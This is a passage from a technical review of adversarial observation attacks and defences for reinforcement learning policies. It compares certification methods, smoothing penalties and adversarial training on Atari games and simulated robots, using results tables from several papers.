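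That range is exact, but in larger networks the intervals become too wide. For example, if two hidden units both copy s₁ and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, so it returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Convex relaxation keeps some of the relationships between units by enclosing each unit's response between straight lines. This narrows the range but usually doesn't make it exact.

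For a DQN policy, the certificate is a proof that the action chosen at s keeps the highest Q-value throughout B(s). Zhang and colleagues counted how often they could prove this while their policies played four Atari games. They trained the policies with SA-DQN, which penalises changes of action near each observation. One version estimated the worst change with a PGD search, and the other bounded it with convex relaxation. The perturbation budget was 1/255, and they attacked the policies with a 10-step PGD search.

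| Game | SA-DQN version | Score without attack | Score under attack | Moves certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| Pong | Convex | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | Convex | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| BankHeist | Convex | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | Convex | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

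Both Pong policies kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, yet the method certified every move of one and no move of the other. A missing certificate may only mean that the computed ranges were too wide, which is likely for a network not trained to keep them narrow, so it is not evidence of a damaging perturbation. But the PGD-trained policy's score of 21 shows only that one myopic attack failed, and a learned adversary might have lowered it.

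The certified Pong policy has a much stronger guarantee. If no permitted perturbation can change any move, the attacked game is identical to the unattacked one, so no adversary, even one that plans ahead, can lower the score in the games that Zhang and colleagues checked.

This argument fails at the first uncertified move, because the game may then enter frames that nobody has checked. In BankHeist, 1.6 per cent of moves lacked a certificate. If those moves are spread evenly through the game, the average D could be as high as 0.016, which is too large for the averaged bound at γ = 0.99. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a certified reward is impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

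Some later methods use search when they can't certify a move. CROP (Wu et al., 2022) can enumerate the moves an attacker could cause at each step and follow the resulting branches to find the lowest total reward. The computation can grow very quickly, since twenty uncertified steps with two possible moves each produce about a million branches.

### Certificates for whole episodes

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is travelling away may not matter, so requiring every move to stay the same is stricter than the task needs.

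Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode. If δₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must keep √(Σ‖δₜ‖²) at or below B but may spend it whenever it does the most damage. Suppose that the noisy policy, without an attack, reaches some total reward with a probability of at least p. Under any such attack, it still reaches that total with a probability of at least

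Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, the guaranteed probability is 0.87 for a budget of 0.1, 0.74 for 0.2 and 0.36 for 0.4. To certify an average return, Kumar and colleagues play thousands of noisy episodes, apply the formula to each possible total, and combine the results.

The same formula was already known for classifiers, where an attack only shifts the centre of the noise. Proving it for an episode is harder because the attacker can adapt. The policy's first action reveals information about the noise in the first observation, and the attacker can use that to choose the second perturbation. The noisy observations then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, so the proof for classifiers fails.

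Kumar and colleagues' proof reduces this attacker to a much simpler one. An attacker who randomises does no better than the best fixed strategy, so the proof can ignore randomised strategies. Working back from the end of the episode, it then shows that moving the budget to an earlier step leaves the worst-case guarantee unchanged, because this kind of noise is the same in every direction and only the size of a perturbation matters. The simplified attacker uses all of B on one number in the first observation. This attack attains the bound in the worst game anyone could construct, and Kumar and colleagues give an example of such a game that lasts a single step. It is not necessarily the most damaging attack in a real game.

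On a pole-balancing task and a version of Pong that stops after one point, the certified returns were higher than those undefended policies achieved under attack. But in a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the certificate was useless. It allows for games in which one perturbation spoils all future reward, whereas a lost point in Pong has little effect on the next. To affect every point, an attacker needs a perturbation budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, but the amount of noise the policy can tolerate does not grow with it.

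The same difficulty arises with robots. The usual Walker2d budget lets an attacker change each of 17 readings by up to 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, which is B = 6.5 as Kumar and colleagues measure it. Keeping B/σ at 1 would require noise 6.5 times as large as the normal variation in each reading, and no policy could walk with readings that noisy.

### Certificates for cautious objectives

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, a different team from the Li and colleagues above, instead certify

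(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ]

with a negative β. The formula marks a policy down for variable returns. With β = −0.2, a policy that always earns 10 scores 10, while one that earns 0 or 20 with equal chances scores only 3.4.

They also smooth the policy with Gaussian noise. They then find the lowest score among all distributions of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one, a set large enough to include those that the attacker can cause. This convex problem reduces to a search over two numbers, using episodes sampled without an attack. The calculation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof justifies this otherwise serious restriction for the two kinds of budget that they test.

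On a simulated moon landing, pole balancing and a machine-maintenance problem, policies trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certified scores than policies trained for the average return, but too much risk aversion lowered the scores. The maintenance problem suggests why. A worn machine costs 2 to repair early and 5 once it fails, so a risk-averse policy repairs at a lower level of wear. Misreading the wear is then less likely to change its decision, but an overly cautious policy wastes money on needless repairs.

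Budgets in the moon landing task ran up to 1, with noise of only 0.05. The Gaussian formula gives a total variation distance of up to 0.95 at a budget of 0.2, close to the maximum of 1. So for most of that range, the certificate contains very little information about how the policy normally performs.

### The smoothed policy and the deployed one

A smoothing certificate covers the policy with the noise added. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its simulations, four robots share one policy and have to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles, each seeing only the 5-by-5 area around it. Ahmed measured the share of robots that reached their goals under 21 combinations of attack and strength.

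To certify an action, Ahmed added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an observation 500 times and estimated the probability p of the most common action. The smoothed policy keeps that action for any perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.1 · Φ⁻¹(p). If p is 0.92, this certified radius is 0.14. Some policies had an extra training term, MACER, that rewards a large radius. Ahmed applied it either during reinforcement learning or afterwards, on recorded runs of an already trained policy.

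| Training | Success without attack | Success in the worst attack setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| MACER afterwards | 59.2% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adversarial training, then MACER afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training, with MACER during fine-tuning | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |

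The policy with the largest certified radius succeeded least often, with and without an attack. Ahmed attributes this to its training data, because the policy ended up in situations that the recorded runs did not contain. It kept its action steady under noise, but the action was often bad.

The table gives success rates for the policies without added noise, and the certificates do not cover those policies. Running any of them with smoothing reduced its success rate to about 65 per cent even without an attack, so Ahmed deploys them unsmoothed and uses the radius only to compare how smooth they are.

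The attacked success rates are not firm lower limits either. At a budget of 0.2, standard PPO succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time under a single FGSM step, but 72.5 per cent under a 10-step PGD search with five restarts. PGD should have been the stronger attack, so its result is probably a poor guide to the worst case, and none of the attacks planned ahead. The certificates cannot provide lower limits here, because the attacks were much larger than the perturbations they cover. If all 75 numbers in a robot's observation can change at once by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 guarantees safety only for changes of up to about 0.016 in each.

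## Do policies that pass local tests survive strategic attacks?

The proven bounds on lost return are usually too loose to be informative at the perturbation budgets that experimenters use on simulated robots, so only experiments can show whether a policy that looks stable in a local test also withstands an attacker who plans ahead.

In December 2025, Li and colleagues attacked standard PPO policies on four robots, using the same budget for every attack on a given robot. Their Walker2d policy, described earlier, lost 3 per cent of its return under MAD and 93 per cent under PA-AD. On Ant, the return was 5,381 without an attack, 5,329 under noise and −3,107 under PA-AD.

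The table adds earlier results for standard PPO. The 2020 rows come from Zhang and colleagues' first paper, and the 2021 rows come from their second. Sun and colleagues added the 2021 figures for PA-AD and reused the rest, so their results are not a separate replication.

| Task and budget | Year | No attack | Noise | MAD | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 2025 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
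| | 2021 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | 2020 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | – | – |
| Ant, 0.15 | 2025 | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| | 2021 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 2025 | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| | 2021 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 2025 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
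| | 2021 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| | 2020 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 | – | – |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 2020 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | – | – |

### Which tests miss the failure

If passing a test means keeping at least 90 per cent of natural return, seven of the 11 rows would pass a noise test, but only two, both on Walker2d, would pass a MAD test. Yet RS removed at least 70 per cent of the return in every row. In the eight rows with strategic attacks, the strongest attack removed at least 82 per cent.

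On Ant, testing with noise misses a failure that MAD largely reveals. The 2025 policy lost 1 per cent of its return under noise and 67 per cent under MAD. Ant has 111 readings, and random errors in that many readings mostly cancel out. The Humanoid policy, which has 376 readings, lost 78 per cent of its return under MAD but scored higher under noise than without it. Its returns varied much more from episode to episode without noise than with it, so a few bad episodes may explain the higher score under noise.

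On Walker2d, both tests can miss the failure. In 2020 and again in 2025, the policy kept 97 per cent of its return under MAD but lost about 80 per cent under RS. The 2025 results do contain a small warning that the averages hide. The standard deviation of returns over 50 episodes rose from 22 without an attack to 675 under MAD. Forty-nine episodes with returns of about 4,600 and one early fall would give roughly that average and spread. A tester who checked the worst episode as well as the average might have suspected a problem.

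RS is better at detecting a weakness than at measuring it. On Ant in 2025, it left a return of 1,097, about 4,200 points above PA-AD's result. Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that on Ant and HalfCheetah, RS makes the robot stop, while the learned adversary makes it move backwards and collect negative rewards, which is why returns can go so low. Hopper and Walker2d can't lose as much this way because their episodes end when they fall, so percentage losses are not comparable between the two pairs of robots.

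Strategic attacks can also miss a policy's weaknesses, so a tester who runs only one of them may get a falsely reassuring result. PA-AD left the 2025 Hopper policy with a return of 823, slightly more than RS did, while the learned adversary left it with 79. Against the 2021 policy, the learned adversary was the weaker attack, leaving a return of 636 compared with 160 under PA-AD.

### Different training runs, different verdicts

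The 2021 Walker2d policy kept only 67 per cent of its return under noise and 64 per cent under MAD, so either test would have revealed its weakness. Zhang and colleagues had trained it with the same settings as the 2020 policy, which kept 97 per cent under both. The 2021 policy's returns also varied more without an attack, with a standard deviation of 635, compared with 38 for the 2020 policy.

The 2021 walker scored lower than the 2025 walker under MAD (2,869 versus 4,507) but higher under PA-AD, a strategic attack (804 versus 336). On all four robots that appear in both years, the policy with the higher return under MAD has the lower return under the strongest attack. This is weak evidence that a higher return under MAD predicts a lower one under strategic attack, since the two MAD returns on Ant differ by only nine points and the teams may have put different amounts of effort into tuning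 their adversaries. But these pairs give a tester no reason to prefer the policy that does better under MAD.

Some of the variation may come from the tests. The 2020 and 2021 papers probably tested the same Hopper network, because the natural returns match almost exactly in average and spread. The returns under MAD and RS are also close. Under noise, however, one paper reports 2,915 and the other 2,101, a gap unlikely to arise by chance over 50 episodes. The two papers may have generated the noise differently.

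Training for longer doesn't seem to remove the weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that longer training can slightly raise the natural return but makes no difference under strong attacks.

Giving the policy a memory changes the MAD result much more than the worst case. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also trained standard PPO policies with an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Across the four robots, these policies kept between 67 and 89 per cent of their natural return under MAD, compared with 26 to 64 per cent for the policies without memory. Under the strongest attack in that paper, most of this advantage disappeared:

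| Task | Return under MAD, no memory | Return under MAD, LSTM | Lowest return, no memory | Lowest return, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,410 | 2,397 | 636 | 784 |
| Walker2d | 2,869 | 2,471 | 1,086 | 1,259 |
| Ant | 1,759 | 3,800 | −872 | −513 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,836 | 4,768 | −660 | −886 |

Under MAD, the LSTM policy for HalfCheetah lost only 15 per cent of its natural return of 5,609, while the policy without memory lost 74 per cent. A tester who relied on MAD would have chosen the LSTM policy, which did worse against the learned adversary.

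### Video games

Atari policies show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues attacked 13 ordinarily trained DQN and A2C policies and averaged each score over 1,000 episodes. With random noise, 12 of the 13 lost less than 5 per cent of their score, but with the PA-AD attack, all 13 lost at least 68 per cent.

The version of MAD for discrete actions gave very uneven results. It lowered a DQN policy's score in Boxing from 96 to 95, while PA-AD lowered it to 19. In RoadRunner, an A2C policy scored 34,367 without an attack, 31,856 under MAD and 2,773 under PA-AD. But in Seaquest, MAD lowered another A2C policy's score from 1,752 to 46, almost as low as the 4 it scored under PA-AD.

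Myopic tests are most misleading when the budget is too small for a myopic attack to succeed but large enough for a strategic one. At a budget of 0.0002, the strategic attack PA-AD reduced a DQN policy's score in Pong to −21, while the myopic attack MAD left it at 15. At a budget of 1/255, about 20 times as large, planning is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a 10-step PGD attack on single moves to cut the scores of standard DQN policies from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

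### One policy for each result

Training a new adversary for every policy takes a lot of compute, so researchers have done it for very few. Li and colleagues trained 17 policies with each method and attacked all of them with noise, a critic-based attack, MAD and RS. They then chose one policy with median results to attack with the learned adversary and PA-AD. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues similarly chose the median of 21 policies and trained 100 to 200 adversaries against it, with different settings.

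Each result for a strategic attack in the PPO table therefore describes one policy over 50 episodes. The standard deviations in these papers measure how much that policy's return varies between episodes, not between training runs. The policy was also chosen for its median results under attacks that need less computation, so it may not be typical under a strategic one. Zhang and colleagues attacked at least 15 standard PPO policies on each task for their 2020 paper, but none of those attacks trained an adversary on whole episodes.

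The robots are all simulated, and the papers reuse the same few tasks. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports rescaled averages for standard PPO that fall in the same order: 0.870 without an attack, 0.595 under MAD, 0.166 under RS, 0.136 under the learned adversary and 0.132 under PA-AD.

A more basic problem with using these results to judge local stability tests is that the return under MAD measures how well the robot copes when its actions change, while a stability test measures how far the actions change. The 2025 Walker2d policy may have altered its torques a great deal under MAD and kept walking anyway. In that case, a stability test would have given a correct warning, and only the return under MAD would have been misleading. The results tables list returns without the matching changes in action, so they can't show whether this happened.

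### Smoothness scores and lost return

Answering this question directly would require measuring the local Lipschitz constant and worst-case return of many ordinarily trained policies. No published study appears to have correlated the two. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, by Barbara, Wang and Manchester, comes closest. It compares standard networks with networks designed to guarantee a chosen limit on the Lipschitz constant.

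In one task, Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy for this task has sharp boundaries where the motor's torque changes direction, so a small misreading near a boundary can reverse the action. They trained 10 policies for each steepness limit, plus 10 without a limit, and tested them from 1,024 starting positions. Their simulator is differentiable, which let them compute how a false reading affects later rewards. The attack used gradient descent to minimise the return over each of four successive 50-step windows, so it accounted for later effects within each window.

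Barbara and colleagues also used a gradient search to estimate each policy's Lipschitz constant. Policies with lower estimates lost less return under attack, and the paper calls the two highly correlated but gives no coefficient. With a budget of 0.11, the attack kept a standard policy from holding the pendulum upright, while a policy with its Lipschitz constant limited to 4 let the pendulum wobble only slightly. Without an attack, the two policies had almost the same return, at −153 and −157. The correlation did not hold at a limit of 3, where the policies were too smooth to control the pendulum well.

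This is good evidence that a smoothness score can predict the damage from a planned attack on a simple system. The result may not hold for ordinary walking policies, because a pendulum with one motor has far fewer ways to fail than a walker. Barbara and colleagues also deliberately varied smoothness over a wide range, and a score that separates very smooth policies from very steep ones may not separate 17 policies trained with the same method.

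Their results for Pong are less tidy. They measured the smallest ℓ2 attack that made each type of network lose the game:

| Network | Steepness limit | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |
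| Sandwich layers | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 99.2 |

Spectral normalisation limits the steepness of each layer separately, while Sandwich layers let some layers be steeper as long as the whole network stays within the limit. The second network in the table has an estimated Lipschitz constant 30 times lower than the standard network's, but an attack half as large was enough to defeat it. The third and fourth networks have almost the same constant, but one withstood attacks twice as large as the other did.

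Barbara and colleagues give attack sizes for 15 combinations of network type and limit. The Spearman rank correlation between the estimated constant and the smallest winning attack is −0.66, on a scale from −1 to 1. Much of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from three combinations that won by fewer than 10 points without an attack, so a small attack was enough to make them lose. Without those three, the correlation is −0.90.

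That figure overstates how well the smoothness score predicts the worst case. Pong isn't differentiable, so Barbara and colleagues used a myopic attack similar to MAD. The Lipschitz estimate measures nearly the same thing as that attack, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. Sun and colleagues' A2C policy for Pong scored 18 under MAD but −13 under PA-AD, which shows how much a myopic attack can miss in this game.

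*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares the smoothness of DQN policies across many training runs on four simplified Atari games. It correlates the size of each network's Jacobian with its best game score, measured without an attack. The correlation was weak, and normalising some layers often made a network less smooth while improving its score.

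## Does training a policy to be smooth protect it?

Two ordinary policies differ in many ways besides smoothness, so it is hard to learn much about the effect of smoothness by comparing them. Deliberately training a policy to be smoother and then attacking it is closer to an experiment. If local stability brings robustness, the smoothed policy should withstand attackers that plan ahead as well as MAD.

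Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 with SA-PPO, which is ordinary PPO plus a penalty on changes in action between nearby observations. They derived the penalty from their bound on how much return an attack can remove, but that bound is too loose to guarantee anything at the usual perturbation budgets.

### The penalty and two ways to compute it

For each state s that the policy visits in training, SA-PPO estimates how far a permitted false observation could move the torques. The penalty is

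κ · ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

where κ sets the weight of the penalty and the other symbols are those of the MAD attack. MAD tries to increase the quantity inside the maximum, so SA-PPO directly trains the policy to change its action less under MAD.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this maximum with either of the two methods described earlier. The Langevin search finds a specific false observation, but perhaps not the worst one, so it can underestimate the penalty. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound. Lowering this bound also limits the true maximum, but if the bound is loose, training may smooth the policy more than necessary.

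For the hand-worked policy a = tanh(2s₁ − s₂) at (0.2, 0.1), with a budget of 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the largest change in action is 0.291 and the exact penalty is 0.47 before weighting. A Langevin search that stopped at the smaller peak would give 0.34, while convex relaxation would give at least 0.47.

In the 2020 experiments, the Langevin version kept more return than convex relaxation under the strongest attack on all three robots trained with PPO, for example 6,074 against 4,690 on Humanoid. The order sometimes reversed with DDPG, the paper's other robot-training algorithm. On a task where a cart balances a pole, convex relaxation kept the full score of 1,000, while the Langevin version kept 423.

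### Training on attacked observations

An older and simpler defence is to train the policy while attacking its observations. This works well for image classifiers, but it worked poorly for control policies in these experiments. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, PPO's natural return on Hopper (its return without an attack) fell from 3,168 to 174, and when they attacked every step it fell to 6. The Walker2d policies ended with negative returns. In Pong, a DQN policy trained this way scored 10 without an attack, compared with 21 after ordinary training, and still lost every point under a PGD attack.

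They trained PPO against the weak attack that looks for the lowest V(ŝ), so the policy got little practice against harmful readings. This explains the lack of protection, but not why some policies could no longer walk. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, blame problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns from new data.

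The collapse may also be partly due to the details of training. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, policies trained against a critic-based attack reached natural returns of 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d, but their worst returns were 291 and 733, lower than those of standard PPO with no defence.

### What smoothing achieved

SA-PPO did best on HalfCheetah. In 2021, the lowest return that any attack forced on the smoothed policy was 3,028, compared with −660 for standard PPO. However, smoothing made the robot slower, and the return without an attack fell from 7,117 to 3,632. Judged on average return alone, the smoothed policy is better only if the worst attack occurs in more than about 49 per cent of episodes. An owner who is more concerned about a single crash than about slow movement would choose it at a much lower attack rate.

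Smoothing can achieve little, as results on Hopper show. In 2020, the convex version's return fell from 3,704 to 3,443 under MAD, but to 1,236 under RS. A tester who used only MAD would have measured a loss of 7 per cent, when the loss was at least 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then tried larger values of κ, but none closed the gap. At κ = 1, the return without an attack was only 1,436, less than their best Hopper policy kept under the strongest attack.

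Li and colleagues trained SA-PPO again in 2025 and added PA-AD to the attacks:

| Task | Year | No attack | MAD | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2021 | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | – |
| | 2025 | 4,780 | 3,759 | 2,727 | 1,443 | 1,551 |
| Ant | 2021 | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | – |
| | 2025 | 5,367 | 5,114 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |
| Walker2d | 2021 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | – |
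| | 2025 | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| Hopper | 2021 | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | – |
| | 2025 | 3,518 | 3,045 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 |

In all eight rows, the lowest return is higher than that of the standard PPO policy in the same paper, so smoothing helps. But it helps much more against MAD than against planned attacks. The 2025 policies kept between 79 and 99 per cent of their natural return under MAD, and between 20 and 44 per cent under the strongest attack. The 2025 walker had the largest gap, keeping 99 per cent under MAD and 20 per cent under PA-AD.

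The HalfCheetah result did not replicate. The 2025 policy ran nearly as fast as standard PPO but lost 70 per cent of its return when the learned adversary attacked it. A weaker smoothness penalty would explain both its speed and its vulnerability.

The worst-case return reported for Walker2d in 2021 may also be too high. The 2021 policy's natural return matches the 2020 policy's in both average and spread, so the two papers probably tested the same network. The combined RS and MAD attack had already reduced the 2020 policy's return to 2,076, more than 800 points below the 2021 worst case.

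Belaire and colleagues argue that smoothing makes a successful attack less likely but no less damaging, and that no training can make every pair of similar observations produce the same action. The argument fits games best, where a false observation either changes the move or doesn't. A robot with a smoothed policy still responds to every false reading, but more weakly, and on HalfCheetah in 2021 that was enough to protect it. Belaire and colleagues instead train the policy on its beliefs about the true state, minimising the expected gap between its value with and without an adversary while keeping its ordinary value high.

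### Training against an adversary that also learns

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses. A network can react too sharply to its input, which smoothing addresses. A policy can also depend too heavily on correct readings, even when it is a simple table like the one that led the agent into traps on the small grid. They propose alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) to address the second weakness.

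ATLA alternates between training a policy and training an adversary, using PPO to update each while the other's weights stay fixed. The policy learns from the perturbed observations it receives. Using the true observations for its updates instead made the results worse.

They also gave some policies an LSTM memory, and added a smoothness penalty to some of those. Each entry below gives the natural return, then the lowest return across six types of attack, for the median policy of 21.

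| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothing | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

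ATLA without memory had a lower worst return than SA-PPO on all four robots. (The paper's text says this version did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table shows the opposite.) ATLA without memory did especially badly on Ant, perhaps because an adversary that must set 111 readings learns slowly and misses many weaknesses during training.

Combining smoothing with ATLA and memory did best on every robot. Adding the smoothing raised the worst return by about 3,000 points on Ant and 2,300 on HalfCheetah, but by only 20 on Walker2d. Smoothness therefore helps a great deal on some robots, though it is rarely enough alone. The combined HalfCheetah policy also ran much faster than SA-PPO's, so robustness did not require most of the speed loss seen with SA-PPO. The six attacks did not include PA-AD, so the true worst-case returns may be lower.

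### When the adversary is too strong

In December 2025, Li and colleagues studied training that directly maximises the worst-case return, which they call adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). The resulting policies resisted attacks but performed poorly without them. On Ant, the strongest attack reduced the return by only 4 per cent, but the policy's return without an attack was just 1,709 points, 68 per cent lower than standard PPO's.

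One proposed explanation is that ARPO can get stuck before it reaches a better policy. Suppose a slow shuffle and a well-practised fast stride are both hard to disrupt, but the gaits between them are easy to disrupt. Standard training can pass through those gaits because it scores them only by their return without an adversary. ARPO scores each gait by its return under the strongest adversary, so any small change from the shuffle lowers the score, and training stops there. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck in this way.

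How much this lowers return seems to depend on the implementation. ATLA has the same goal, and its HalfCheetah policy without memory reached a natural return of 5,417 in 2021, whereas ARPO's reached 1,412. But ATLA's adversary may have been weaker.

Bilevel ARPO (BARPO) trains the policy against a weaker adversary, which shows it the observation that changes its action probabilities most, as MAD does, instead of the one that lowers the return most. The full version also mixes in the standard PPO objective. Unlike SA-PPO, BARPO does not penalise a change of action in itself, so the policy may respond differently to a false reading than to the true one as long as it still earns reward.

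| Task | ARPO, no attack | ARPO, lowest | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, MAD | BARPO, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 3,437 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 4,750 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 4,729 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 4,843 | 2,825 |

The standard objective doesn't explain these gains by itself. When Li and colleagues added it to ARPO, the natural returns came close to BARPO's or slightly exceeded them on three robots. But BARPO's worst return was nearly three times the modified ARPO's on HalfCheetah and more than twice as high on Ant. On Hopper, BARPO's 1,340 is barely higher than SA-PPO's 1,286.

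BARPO's policies still do far better under the MAD attack, which resembles their training, than under the strongest attack. This is consistent with the theory behind the substitute adversary, which shows that when an attacker follows the gradient of the return, the damage grows at least in proportion to the change in action probabilities. The theory doesn't show that the perturbation with the largest change is the most harmful, and in the tanh example a smaller change did nearly three times as much damage.

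### Does a best robust policy exist?

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy. Li and colleagues say that in most practical tasks one exists and is the same policy that is optimal without an attack. Both results are correct because the two groups give the adversary different perturbation sets.

When an adversary can change what a policy observes, there may be no optimal policy. For example, take a robot with a single choice to make. In state 1, turning left earns 1 and turning right earns 0. In state 2, the rewards are reversed. The adversary can show either state in place of the other. Always turning left has a worst-case value of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and always turning right has the opposite. An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy in every state, so it would need a worst-case value of 1 in both. No policy can achieve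 this, because it would have to turn left on every observation to guarantee 1 in state 1, and turn right on every observation to guarantee 1 in state 2.

The same example shows why randomness can help. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average in each state, and no deterministic policy earns that much in both. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

"Optimal" here means best in every state at once, but training usually maximises an average over starting states. If the robot starts in state 1 seven times out of ten, always turning left gives the highest worst-case average, 0.7. The lack of an optimal policy therefore matters less in practice than it might seem.

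The intrinsic SA-MDP rules the example out because its adversary may only show observations that call for the same action as the true state. The policy that is optimal without an attack therefore acts the same under attack and loses no reward.

The theorem applies only if real perturbations satisfy that condition. In Pong, changing each pixel by one brightness level doesn't alter which way the paddle should move. For a robot, the best torque usually varies with the pose, so a slightly wrong knee angle has a slightly different best torque, except where the best torque is already at its limit. The resulting loss may be tiny, but the condition fails. The usual box of radius ε, which Li and colleagues also use in their robot experiments, can contain many readings whose best torque differs from that of the true pose.

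### Networks that cannot be steep

A penalty encourages smoothness only at the states that training visits. Some designers instead build the network so that it cannot exceed a chosen Lipschitz constant anywhere.

**SortRL**, from *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* by Nie, Ji and colleagues, is a network design for policies that choose from a finite list of actions. Each unit adds a constant to every input, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does any entry in the sorted list. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1, so the output can't change by more than ε either. The same bound holds for the whole network, which outputs a score for each action. An attack can therefore lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise another action's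 by at most ε, so if the best action leads by more than 2ε, the policy's choice is guaranteed to stay the same.

These networks are hard to train with reinforcement learning, so Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary policy as a teacher. They record its actions in 100,000 game states and train the SortRL network to copy them with as large a lead as possible. The attack scores below are for a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 5/255, and the certified share is for a budget of 1/255.

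| Game | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, attacked | SA-DQN, attacked | SortRL moves certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 33.9 | 27.7 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner | 43,697 | 40,905 | 3,350 | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,324 | 1,318 | 1,130 | 99.69% |

This is strong evidence for smoothness in video games, where smoothing does little harm to performance because similar images almost always require the same move. In Pong at 1/255, the certificate also covers attackers that plan ahead, in the games that the authors checked. At 5/255, the scores have been tested only against myopic attacks.

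**Lipschitz-bounded layers.** Barbara and colleagues also show that the way a network enforces its Lipschitz limit matters. All four of their designs use layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, then scale the network up to the chosen limit. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the layer's largest stretching factor, so the layer preserves distances in one direction and may shrink them in others. After several layers, the network can be much flatter than the limit requires. Cayley layers avoid this by using matrices that preserve every length, as rotations do.

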